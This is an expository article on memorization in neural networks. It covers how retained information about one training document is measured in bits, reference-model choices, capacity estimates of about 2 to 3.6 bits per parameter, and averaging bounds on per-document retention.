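# How much information a trained network can retain about any single document

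## What does it mean for a network to retain a document?

Training a neural network on a large body of text leaves information about that text inside the network. For most documents (a document being one item of training data, such as a web page, a book or a patient record), the trace is faint, and thousands of other pages would have taught the network the same things. For a few, the trace is close to a full copy. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, its complaint showed GPT-4 continuing *Times* articles for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) starts from this episode and tries to define what it means for a model to contain a text. The answer matters to patients whose records were used in training, and to anyone who must check that a model no longer contains dangerous technical knowledge.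 Information theory provides a unit for what the network retains, the bit, and may let us set lower or upper bounds on how much of a document is in the network.

### Probability as code length

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, determine what those operations do, and large language models have billions of them. These models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, typically around five characters long in the data behind *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026). At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the token that does come next slightly more probable. It doesn't store documents separately, so anything the model retains of a document is in its parameters, in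 a form that researchers barely understand, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026).

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. An event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a token to which the model assigned a probability of one half carries 1 bit, a token at one eighth carries 3, and a token at probability 1 carries none. The entropy of a source of text is the average number of bits carried by everything it might produce. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can use fewer bits than that on average.

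Arithmetic coding nearly achieves these bit counts in practice, by turning any predictive model into a file compressor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through an example with the string AIXI. Sender and receiver both hold the model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces as wide as the model's probabilities for the first letter. A has probability 0.45, so the sender keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. I has probability 0.6 after A, which narrows the interval to 0.09–0.36, and each remaining letter narrows it further in the same way. The final interval's width equals the probability of the whole string, and the sender transmits a binary number that identifies it, here 0101010. Identifying an interval of width p takes about −log₂ p bits, and *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) puts the overhead at no more than 2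 bits.

A document's code length is the number of bits needed to write it down with a model's help. It equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives the document. That probability is the product of the document's token probabilities, so the code length is the sum of the code lengths of its tokens, which is the same sum that training reduces.

Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, to compress the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 8.9 percent of their original size, compared with 32.3 percent for the standard tool gzip. With the model's parameters included, the compressed file was fourteen times the size of the original. But the 8.9 percent figure combines the effects of Llama 2's command of English, its general knowledge, and whatever it had kept from particular Wikipedia pages in its training data.

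### Subtracting what the model could have worked out

A short code length is therefore poor evidence of retention. *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) uses the example of the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" and its answer. The answer has 31 digits, which take about 103 bits to encode if treated as random. A model that has learned to multiply needs almost no bits to encode them, whether or not the question and answer appeared in its training data.

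A model can also complete a passage of ordinary prose word for word when that passage was not in its training data. Liu and colleagues, in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), took passages that a model could complete word for word, removed them from the training data and trained again. The new model still completed some of them, including a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office and a run of weekdays and dates. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, many of the passages the model could complete were software licenses and other boilerplate.

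Morris and colleagues deal with this by subtraction. They compare the trained model with a reference model, one that has the general patterns of the data but never trained on the document in question. The retained information, which they call "unintended memorization", is

retained bits = (code length under the reference model) − (code length when both models are available).

The information a network retains about a document is a form of mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Someone who has only the reference model, which captures general patterns, needs a certain number of bits to specify the document. Access to the trained model lowers that number, and the reduction is the information the trained model holds about the document beyond those patterns.

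Strictly, mutual information is an average over many possible datasets and training runs, while an auditor has one document and one model. Morris and colleagues therefore restate the definition in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given text. Nobody can compute that length in general, so they substitute the code lengths that the models supply. For the case where both models are available, they use whichever gives the document the larger probability:

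retained bits ≈ log₂ max(p_trained, p_reference) − log₂ p_reference.

Suppose a 1,000-token document takes 3 bits per token to encode under the reference model and 2.9 under the trained one. The code lengths are 3,000 and 2,900 bits, so the network retains an estimated 100 bits about the document. The typical probability of the correct token rises only from 12.5 percent to 13.4 percent, but these gains multiply over the whole document, and the trained model gives the text about 10³⁰ times the probability that the reference model does. If the trained model took 3.1 bits per token, the estimate would be zero rather than minus 100, because a coder with both models could use the reference model instead.

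The estimate is not a proven upper or lower bound, because each model's code length is only an upper limit on the shortest possible description, and the difference between two upper limits can be too high or too low. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) similarly warns that, in its own measurements on natural text, a gain in a model's code length need not equal the true mutual information.

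### The choice of reference model

The measured amount of retained information depends on the reference model, even when the trained model stays the same. In the toy case, the trained model retains 600 bits about the document when measured against a weaker reference model that needs 3.5 bits per token, but none when measured against a stronger one that needs 2.8.

At one extreme, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures a classifier against a predictor that gives every label equal probability, so everything the network has learned, including general rules, counts as "total memorisation". *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter, using an artificial grammar whose rules the experimenters knew completely. A familiar sequence took 35.44 bits to encode under a naive model and 20.93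 bits with perfect knowledge of the grammar. Any good learner could save those 14.51 bits, so the paper counts only compression below 20.93 bits as memorization.

For English, nobody has the equivalent of the 20.93, so researchers must use a stand-in, and each stand-in has its own bias. *TRAP* (2026) describes a problem with using a general-purpose reference model after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset). The reference model discounts grammar and common phrases but not the patterns of the new task, so a model that has merely learned the task well appears to be memorizing, even on passages it was never trained on. Morris and colleagues tried both a reference model of the same size as the tested model and a stronger "oracle". The better the reference model predicts the text, the fewer bits are left to attribute to the document. A reference model that was trained on the document,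 or on a near-copy, hides retention altogether.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difficulty with an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn to recite a German paragraph perfectly. The German speaker could have guessed much of it, and so had less to memorize. To test how this affects measurements, they trained the model Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial language and tracked three strings that appeared with different frequencies. By a fixed threshold of accuracy, the most frequent string was memorized first, at the sixth pass through the data, and the other two at the tenth and twelfth. When they instead compared the model with one trained without the string, the order reversed. A frequent string shares more of its rules with the rest of the data, so even a model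 trained without it predicts it well, and a model trained on it has to predict it better still before this comparison shows memorization.

The choice of reference model always affects the measured number of bits, so a figure means little unless its author says which model they used. The cleanest choice for an audit is a model trained the same way on the same data without the document, but that requires a second training run.

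### Four questions that sound alike

Two people who disagree about whether a model "memorized" a document are often answering different questions.

Retaining a document may mean that the model can be made to produce its text, which is called extraction. The toy document fails this test because, despite the 100 retained bits, the trained model has only a 2⁻²⁹⁰⁰ chance of generating it from scratch. Cooper and Grimmelmann define memorization as the possibility of reconstructing, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a training text. They also insist on checking whether the words came from the model or the prompt. ChatGPT can repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* when asked, but it repeats a parody about spices that they wrote for the test equally well, because the prompt already contains the words.

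The other may be asking whether anyone can tell that the document was in the training set, which researchers call membership inference. This can succeed where extraction fails. Morris and colleagues report a membership score of 0.97 out of 1 in a case where they could extract nothing. For the toy document, a gap of 100 bits between the two models stands out if the gap usually stays within 10 bits on texts that neither has seen, but not if it often reaches 200.

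Whether the document changed the model is another separate question, which can be tested by comparing models trained with and without it. If a training set contains 500 copies of a poem, deleting one copy changes almost nothing, even though the model may recite the poem flawlessly. A document can also change a model's behavior on other subjects even if the model cannot recite it.

The last question is how many bits about the document the weights contain, whether or not the network uses them. For image classifiers, Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information*, compare the distributions of weights that training produces with and without a given example. Ordinary training with a fixed random seed produces a single set of weights instead of a distribution, which makes the measure infinite. They therefore add random noise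 to the weights, and the measure then depends on the squared distance between the two sets of weights, scaled by the noise. The choice of noise is arbitrary, so this measure has an arbitrary element too. They found that the information an example gives to the weights behaves quite differently from the information it gives to the network's predictions. The estimate of Morris and colleagues is based only on predictions, so it could miss bits in the weights that don't affect the probability of the text.

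### Wording and facts

A network can retain a document's wording or the facts it states, which other documents may also state. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, distinguish verbatim memorization, where the model reproduces the exact tokens, from factual memorization, where it can answer questions about the content in other words. They had GPT-4o invent events and describe them in news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other formats, then trained Llama and Gemma models on some of the results. Because the events were invented, no other source could have supplied the facts. Models often learned the facts without the wording, and the two kinds of memorization occurred under different conditions. Training on bare structured lists of the facts improved question answering least, and varied documents about the same events improved it more. But some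 results suggest that the models relied partly on the general character of the fictional data rather than on individual facts.

*Hubble* (2025), which introduces a set of models built for memorization research, tests whether a model retains wording separately from content. It inserts one of two paraphrases into the training data and checks which one the model assigns a higher probability. Both paraphrases have the same content, so a higher probability for the inserted one can only reflect its wording. This effect began to appear with as few as four copies of the inserted paraphrase.

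Whether a fact counts as retained from a document depends on how widely it appears in other documents. If 10,000 pages give the boiling point of a solvent, a reference model trained on 9,999 of them already has it, so the fact doesn't count as retained from the last page. Removing that page would not remove the fact either. A diagnosis that appears in a single patient record counts in full, but it may amount to only about 10 bits, which is enough to pick one diagnosis out of a thousand equally likely ones. A small number of retained bits can therefore be a serious breach of privacy, while several thousand might be only the text of a software license.

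### Floors and ceilings

A floor is a proven minimum of retained information, and extraction is the usual way to establish one. If a trained model, given the first 50 tokens of a passage, reliably produces the next 50, and a reference model would need 3 bits to encode each of those 50 tokens, then the trained model holds about 150 bits about that stretch of text. The floor's reliability depends on the quality of the reference model. Counting from 1 to 1,000 on request, an example from Ghosh and colleagues, establishes no floor because any capable model could do it.

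A failed extraction does not set an upper limit on how much of a document a network retains. Cooper and Grimmelmann recount that OpenAI had claimed its training methods kept ChatGPT from memorizing. Researchers led by a Google DeepMind team then told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it began to output passages of training data that had been in its parameters all along.

A ceiling is a proven maximum, so it has to cover every way of reading the network, including ways nobody has invented yet. Some training procedures limit by design how much any one record can affect the result, and differential privacy is the best known. One ceiling follows from the definition: the toy document cannot leave more than 3,000 bits, because at that point the trained model predicts every token with certainty. The size of the network sets another, since a network cannot hold more about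 one document than it can hold in total. That limit is far too loose to help, because a billion parameters stored at 16 bits each come to 16 billion bits, over five million times the code length of the toy document. A useful ceiling has to start from how much of that space training can fill.

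## How much can a whole network store?

A network cannot hold more bits than its weights occupy. If each of its P parameters takes b bits of memory, the weights have 2^(bP) possible settings. A network that can learn any one of M datasets needs a different setting for each, so log₂ M cannot exceed bP. The argument assumes that the dataset is random and the network's designers did not know it in advance. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that a designer who did know it could build it into the architecture and need no trainable parameters.

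Training fills only part of that space. Estimates of how much it fills range from about 0.8 to 3.8 bits per parameter, and comparing them requires knowing what each experiment trained its networks to store.

### Random strings

Morris and colleagues used random strings, which a network can retain but cannot work out from general patterns. Each dataset had N strings of S tokens, with every token drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of V. A token then carries log₂ V bits, and the dataset carries N × S × log₂ V. For example, a string of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random strings also make the reference model easy to choose, because no model that has not seen them can predict them better than one that gives every token probability 1/V. If the trained network can encode the string in fewer than 704 bits, the difference is the information it retained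 about that string.

The networks followed the design of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. Morris and colleagues trained versions with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, added up the bits saved over all the strings, and repeated the process with more and more strings. When there were few strings, the network learned them all, and the total equaled the entropy of the dataset. Beyond a certain point the total stopped rising, and each extra string left fewer bits for the others. The maximum total was proportional to the size of the network, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A million-parameter network would therefore be full after about 5,100 of the 64-token strings.

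Numerical precision made little difference to how much the networks stored. Networks trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, held 3.51 bits per parameter, while those trained in float32, which takes twice the memory, held 3.83, only 9 percent more. Even the 16-bit networks used less than a quarter of the 16 bits that each parameter could theoretically hold.

These figures describe how much the networks stored after training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, settles on one of many possible settings of the weights, and a better method might find a setting that holds more. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter therefore estimates capacity for this architecture with this training procedure, and is only a lower bound for the architecture itself.

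### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts instead of tokens. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. These attributes carry 47.6 bits per person, including about 16 for the birth date and 1 for the gender. The biographies also mention the city where each person works, but the employer determines that city, so it adds no information.

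They then wrote the attributes up as English sentences, such as one in which a person "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" at some university, and trained networks on the text. The stock phrases don't count toward the result. In terms of code length, the measure is

retained bits = N × (log₂ N₀ − code length of a name) + N × (log₂ S₀ − code length of the attributes),

where N is the number of people in the dataset, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million) and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. A perfect network needs no bits for the attributes once it has the name. But even a perfect network cannot guess whose biography comes next, so a name costs it at least log₂ N bits. With 10 million people, knowing the list of names saves only 4 bits per person. Allen-Zhu and Li prove, for a closely related dataset, that the weights must hold at least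 this much information on average over random datasets, apart from small correction terms. That makes their measurements floors as well.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks at every size from 1 million to 500 million parameters stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. Depth and width hardly mattered. Networks based on LLaMA and Mistral, two newer transformer designs, did about as well as GPT-2. So did a version of GPT-2 without its feed-forward layers, although many researchers had assumed that those layers store facts. With 100 exposures per fact, the best networks stored about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one encounter with the fact in any wording, so a single pass through a large web collection may include thousands of exposures to a famous fact and one to an obscure fact.

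Allen-Zhu and Li also compressed their networks after training. Rounding each weight to 8 bits barely reduced how much the networks stored. They still held 2 bits per 8-bit parameter, a quarter of the ceiling. Rounding to 4 bits cut storage to 0.7 bits per parameter. A 4-bit parameter could still have held 2 bits, so the loss came from this way of rounding. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that training at the lower precision from the start might avoid it.

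A network can store facts without being able to answer questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned networks to answer questions about half of the people in the biographies. When the biographies came in many wordings, the networks could mostly answer questions about the other half too. When each person had one fixed biography, the networks stored almost as many bits, but earlier work by the same pair had found that such networks can recite the text and answer almost no questions about it. Testing them only with questions would badly underestimate how much they store.

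Other training data can also keep a network from reaching its capacity. In one test, an eighth of the training text described people the networks saw 100 times each. The rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom the networks never saw. Storage of the repeated facts fell by a factor of 20, and the networks learned a negligible amount about the other people. The drop was only a factor of 1.3 when the repeated facts appeared 1,000 times. There was no drop when the rest of the text described the same thousand people over and over. Putting a special marker in front of the repeated biographies reduced the drop to a factor of 2. A network trained on ordinary web text, which contains many rarely repeated facts, may therefore store well under 2 bits per parameter.

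### Why the estimates differ

The lowest estimate comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, which fits a slope of 0.785 bits per parameter. Its networks had to match four random tokens to a label chosen at random from 115, so each example could contribute at most 6.8 bits. The experiment counts only the labels, whereas Morris and colleagues count every token of a string.

The training conditions were also much less favorable to memorization. Weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero during training, was set high, and dropout switched off a random fifth of certain internal signals at each step. Engineers use both partly to discourage memorization. The networks had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and the experimenters measured the final weights even if the network had stored more earlier. The paper describes its figure as the storage achieved on the datasets it tried,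 and does not claim that this is the most the architecture could hold.

The gap between 3.6 and 2 is harder to explain. A network trained on the biographies must also learn English phrasing, which isn't counted, and rewording spreads each fact over many sentences. A random string may also be easier to store, because a few opening tokens identify it and hundreds of bits follow in a fixed order, whereas a name leads to only 48 bits in an order that changes. These reasons are plausible, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much each one contributes.

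The number of bits stored per parameter depends on which parameters are counted. GPT-2 has an embedding table, which gives each token in the vocabulary its own row of trainable numbers. The biographies use only 3,275 of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, so Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the unused rows, which reduces the count for the smallest standard GPT-2 from 124 million parameters to 88 million. If that network stored 2 bits for each of the 88 million, it would store 1.4 bits per parameter with the full table included.

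### Facts that outnumber the parameters

*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, October 2026) challenges all of these estimates, and the embedding table matters far more here. The paper reports that the number of facts a transformer can memorize grows exponentially with its width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. If parameters outside the embedding table stored these facts, a large network's capacity would be far greater than 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter.

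Their facts are triples of a subject, a relation and an object, on the model of (Paris, capital of, France), but with random objects. With n entities and three relations there are N = 3n facts, and every entity and relation has a token of its own. For each N, they looked for the narrowest one-layer network that could name every object correctly. They showed the network all the facts up to 40,000 times and used an automated search to tune the training settings. The width d that the network needed rose from about 3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920 facts, close to the curve

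d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

A statistical test rejected every other formula they tried, including a power law.

Outside the embedding table, a one-layer network of width d has 12d² + 15d parameters, which is 4,617 when d is 19. The 49,920 facts involve 16,640 entities, so each fact's object carries about 14 bits and the whole set about 700,000. Even at 32 bits each, the 4,617 parameters could hold at most 147,744 bits, so most of the information must be in the table. With 16,643 tokens and a width of 19, the table has 316,217 trainable numbers, or 99 percent of the network's parameters.

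Basareh and colleagues make the full count themselves and get 2.18 bits per parameter. The figure is 0.72 for their smallest dataset and levels off between 2.04 and 2.19 once there are 1,560 facts or more. The formula implies this, because the table has about N/3 rows of width d, and d grows with log N. The table's size therefore grows roughly as N log N, as does the information in N random facts. The result about width is correct for networks that add a row of parameters for every new entity. It gives no reason to think that a GPT-2-style network can store more per parameter than Allen-Zhu and Li found, although Basareh and colleagues suggest that language models may have much more capacity than earlier studies estimated.

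One of their tests supports this reading. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the vocabulary 48-fold, from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations. The necessary width rose from 6 to 45, which increased the parameters outside the table from 522 to about 25,000. The rest of the network had to grow because the smaller table could store less. Counting all parameters, the network stores about 2.2 bits per parameter with the large vocabulary and about 1.8 with the small one.

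Depth gives a similar result. At a fixed width of 8, a network with one layer memorized about 730 facts, and a network with 16 layers memorized about 4,850, or about 6.6 times as many. But the larger set of facts also needs a larger table, and with the table's parameters included, both networks store close to 2 bits per parameter.

The figure of 2 bits per parameter does not hold for every network design. When Basareh and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-3, a more recent open design, it memorized 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while GPT-2 needed a width of about 14. That works out to about 5.3 bits per parameter if OLMo-3 uses a single embedding table for input and output, as their GPT-2 networks do, or 2.7 if it uses two. Both figures are higher than the GPT-2 result but well below the ceiling set by the memory.

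The paper's strongest argument concerns training. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, which they say is as far as earlier studies went, the necessary width grew roughly as N^0.75 instead of log N. They criticize Morris and colleagues for fixing the number of training steps, so that each string appears less often as the dataset grows. They also criticize *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (Lu et al., 2024), which estimated that memorizing the online database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters. Its networks trained for 50 to 200 passes through the data, though its results showed recall still improving up to 1,000. Poor training can make a network's capacity look smaller than it is, which is one more reason to treat measured capacities as lower bounds.

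### What the theorems allow

Theoretical results appear to allow far more storage than any experiment has found. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) prove that a transformer can memorize one label for each of N input sequences with about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no transformer of the kind they study can do it with substantially fewer. A million labels would need on the order of a thousand parameters.

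Each parameter in Kajitsuka and Sato's construction, however, needs about √N bits, so storing a million labels takes roughly a thousand parameters of a thousand bits each. The total is about a million bits, the same as the information in a million yes-or-no labels. Kajitsuka and Sato note this and conclude that their construction is also close to optimal in total bits. At 16 or 32 bits per parameter, the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the information stored, as it did in the experiments.

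The theorem also depends on conditions that training may not meet. The vectors that represent different tokens must not lie too close together. Without such a condition, a feed-forward network needs at least (N − 1)/2 parameters to memorize N arbitrary points, according to an older result that Kajitsuka and Sato cite. The proof constructs the weights by hand and doesn't show that gradient descent would find them.

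Other theorems give different counts because they cover a different task. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) counts distinct contexts instead of documents, since many documents can share the same opening words. It also requires the network to output a probability for every token in the vocabulary instead of a single label. According to Kajitsuka and Sato's comparison, the number of parameters must then grow with the number of contexts times the vocabulary size.

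### From small networks to frontier models

All of the direct measurements come from networks far smaller than the ones people use.

| Experiment | What it counts | Largest network, in parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Every token of a random string | 20 million | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Names and attributes of invented people | 500 million | 2, or 1 at 100 exposures |
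| Basareh and colleagues (GPT-2 design) | Objects of random triples | 320,000 | 2.2 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | One random label per example | 21,000 | 0.8 |

The largest open models have more than a trillion parameters, over 2,000 times as many as the largest network in the table. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same 2 bits per parameter across a 500-fold range of sizes, which is some reason to expect that ratio in larger networks. They extrapolate that a network with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the facts in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. But they stopped at 500 million parameters, partly because of the computing required. One of their larger runs occupied 64 specialized processors for 8.5 days.

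Measuring a frontier model's capacity in the same way would require training one on random data. The closest substitute is to ask trained models obscure questions. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) put about 1,300 factual questions to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size alone explained 91 percent of the variation between models. Between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models did not recall significantly more than older ones of the same size, so design improvements do not appear to have greatly increased the number of facts stored per parameter.

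The results show only that factual recall keeps increasing with model size well beyond the range of the laboratory experiments. They do not confirm 2 bits per parameter, or any other number. Li estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits to specify. At that rate, all the questions together cover about 12,000 bits, a tiny sample of what a trillion-parameter model could hold.

Many of the largest models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters in total but uses about 22 billion for any one token. Capacity appears to depend on the total number of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li tested networks with 32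 experts per layer that used only 8.8 percent of their parameters at a time. These networks stored less per total parameter than ordinary networks by a factor of 1.3, or 1.5 at 100 exposures. If only the active parameters counted, the drop would have been about elevenfold. On Li's questions, total size also predicted the scores of 41 full-sized mixture-of-experts models better than active size did, explaining 67 percent of the variation compared with 41 percent.

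Extrapolating the estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter to a network with a trillion parameters in total gives capacities of 2 trillion and 3.6 trillion bits. The proven ceiling, at 16 bits per parameter, remains 16 trillion bits, because none of the experiments rules out a training method that fills more of the space. Capacity is harder to estimate for closed models because their developers seldom publish the number of parameters. Li's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, inferred from its answers, has a 90 percent range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. At 2 bits each, the model's capacity could be about 3 to 30 trillion bits.

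## How much room does total capacity leave for one document?

A network's capacity, divided evenly across its training data, leaves very little room for any one document. Morris and colleagues mention Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At their estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. For a document of 1,000 tokens, that share is about 2 bits, while writing the document out in full takes around 3,000 bits.

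The division makes sense only if the bits retained about separate documents cannot add up to more than the capacity. This is provably true for independent documents.

### The averaging bound

Let W be the trained weights and I(W; D) the mutual information between the weights and a document D. For two documents, the information in the weights about the pair splits into two parts:

I(W; D₁, D₂) = I(W; D₁) + I(W; D₂ | D₁).

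The last term is the information that W provides about D₂ to someone who already has D₁. If the documents are independent, D₁ alone is no help in guessing D₂, and having it cannot make the weights less informative about D₂. The last term is therefore at least I(W; D₂). Adding the other documents one at a time gives

I(W; D₁) + … + I(W; Dₙ) ≤ I(W; D₁, …, Dₙ) ≤ H(W) ≤ bP,

where H(W) is the entropy of the weights and bP is the memory they occupy, in bits.

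Real documents share a language and many subjects, so they are not independent. Morris and colleagues assume that they become independent once the general patterns are known, and prove the bound with every quantity measured relative to a reference model that has those patterns. But the patterns still take up room in the weights. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that they take up so much that the room left for arbitrary facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the raw parameter count.

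When a network is trained on random strings, the total information it retains comes close to its estimated capacity. Morris and colleagues trained a network of about 670,000 parameters on 4,096 random strings. With strings of 64 tokens, it retained about 560 of the 704 bits in each. With strings four times as long, it retained only about 600 of 2,816, because it was already near capacity.

### Budgets for real models

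The average number of bits per token is the bits per parameter divided by the training tokens per parameter. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), training that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget takes 7 to 20 tokens per parameter. To get a small model that is cheap to run, developers train it for much longer, on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. The Llama model is in between, at 1,875.

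| Training tokens per parameter | Bits per 1,000-token document, at 2 bits per parameter | At 3.6 bits per parameter | At 16 bits per parameter (all the memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 180 | 800 |
| 1,875 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 8.5 |
| 60,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

Only the last column is a proven ceiling on the average, and it applies to weights stored at 16 bits. The other two columns are based on measured capacities. All three assume the training data has no repeats.

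Some evidence suggests that ordinary text does fill a network. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes a model with 6 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model has a capacity of about 0.2 bits per 1,000 tokens. Models trained this close to saturation could not learn new information in fine-tuning without losing some of what they had learned.

### What the average permits

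The average of about 2 bits per document could be spread unevenly, with most documents leaving nothing and a few leaving a great deal. Markov's inequality limits how many can be far above the average. Since no document can leave less than 0 bits and the average is 1.92, at most 1.92 percent of the Llama model's documents can have left 100 bits or more. Its 15 trillion tokens make 15 billion such documents, so up to 288 million could have left that much. Alternatively, the network could hold 9.6 million documents in full, at 3,000 bits each, and nothing of the rest. If training could use all 16 bits of each parameter, the 1.92 percent limit would rise to 8.5 percent.

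The bound holds on average over possible datasets, but an auditor has only one. A coding argument shows that nearly the same bound holds for almost any single dataset. The weights file, followed by the documents compressed using the trained model, is a code for the whole dataset. If the documents are random draws from the reference model's distribution, the probability that a code chosen in advance is more than t bits shorter than the reference model's code is at most 2⁻ᵗ. The bits saved on the documents therefore almost never exceed the bits in the weights by more than a handful. The code must also mark whether to decode each document with the trained model or the reference model. If 2 percent need the trained model, the marking takes about 0.14 bits per document, which leaves the limit close to 2 percent.

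The averaging bound puts almost no limit on what a model can retain about a document chosen in advance. A book of 100,000 tokens, at 3 bits per token, contains 300,000 bits of information. A model with 70 billion parameters, at 3.6 bits per parameter, can hold about 252 billion bits, enough for 840,000 such books. Only the book's own information content limits what the model can retain about it. *Autocomplete*, from heise online, reports that Stanford researchers could extract large parts of a Harry Potter novel from commercial models.

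Rass, König and colleagues (2021) make a similar counting argument in *Supervised Machine Learning with Plausible Deniability*. They consider a model that takes k bits to store and training records with H bits of entropy each. They prove that if there are more than k/H records, nobody can recover the whole training set unambiguously, because some other dataset could have produced the same model. The owner can therefore deny that any proposed reconstruction is the real one. But their definition allows the other dataset to differ in only one record, so the theorem doesn't protect a record that appears in every dataset consistent with the model.

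### Duplicates and near-duplicates

The proof assumes that documents are independent, but web pages often copy one another. Suppose 1,000 pages each contain only the same software license, which takes 3,000 bits to encode. A network that stores the license once retains 3,000 bits about each page, which adds up to 3 million bits across all the pages, but it uses only 3,000 bits of capacity. The proof fails at the second page because the first page already contains the license. Given the first page, the weights add no information about the second, so I(W; D₂ | D₁) is zero, while the proof needs it to be at least I(W; D₂).

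One way to repair the bound is to count each distinct text once. The bound then limits the number of texts that leave 100 bits in the network, but those texts may appear on far more than 2 percent of pages. The other way is to include the license in the reference model, which treats the license as general knowledge. The bound then holds for whatever is specific to each page, but no longer covers the license.

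Copies are common enough in training data to matter. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) cites measurements on four older text datasets, which contained up to 19.4 percent exact duplicates and up to 13.6 percent near-duplicates. Developers now routinely remove exact copies, but near-copies are harder to find. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) examined sequences that occur more than once in The Pile, a public training dataset, and found that almost 30 percent also had at least one near-copy that differed by no more than four tokens. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) reports that in later work by the same group at Imperial College London, sequences with 1,000 exact copies also had more than 20,000 near-copies.

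Near-copies also reinforce each other in training. Shilov and colleagues inserted artificial passages of 100 tokens into books and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on those books. They tested how well the model's predictions separated these passages from similar ones it had never seen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.59 for a passage inserted once and 0.90 for ten identical copies. When nine of the ten copies had four tokens replaced, it was still 0.87. Removing exact duplicates therefore doesn't make the documents independent, so the budget of 2 bits per document is only an approximation for real training data.

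### When someone has the other documents

Even for independent documents, the averaging bound limits only what someone can learn about a document from the weights without having any of the other documents. If they have the others, the bound can fail completely.

Suppose the training data consists of three random documents, 1011, 0110 and 1100, and the weights store only their bitwise sum. Each position of the sum is 1 if an odd number of documents have a 1 there, and 0 otherwise, so the weights hold 0001. Someone who sees only these four bits learns nothing about any one document, because all 16 possible values remain equally likely. But someone who also has the first two documents can add them to get 1101, then add that to 0001 to recover the third document, 1100.

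The same trick works with any number of documents. With 15 billion random documents of 3,000 bits each, the weights would still store only 3,000 bits in total. They would contain no information about any document taken alone, but 3,000 bits about it given all the others. Adding up that second figure for every document gives 45 trillion bits.

Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, state the general relationship for independent examples:

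sum of I(W; Dᵢ) ≤ I(W; D₁, …, Dₙ) ≤ sum of I(W; Dᵢ | all the other documents).

Capacity limits the middle quantity and therefore the one on the left, but the one on the right can be much larger. Harutyunyan and colleagues' measure of unique information, which compares an image classifier's weights with and without one example, estimates the quantity on the right, so its total over all examples can exceed the network's capacity.

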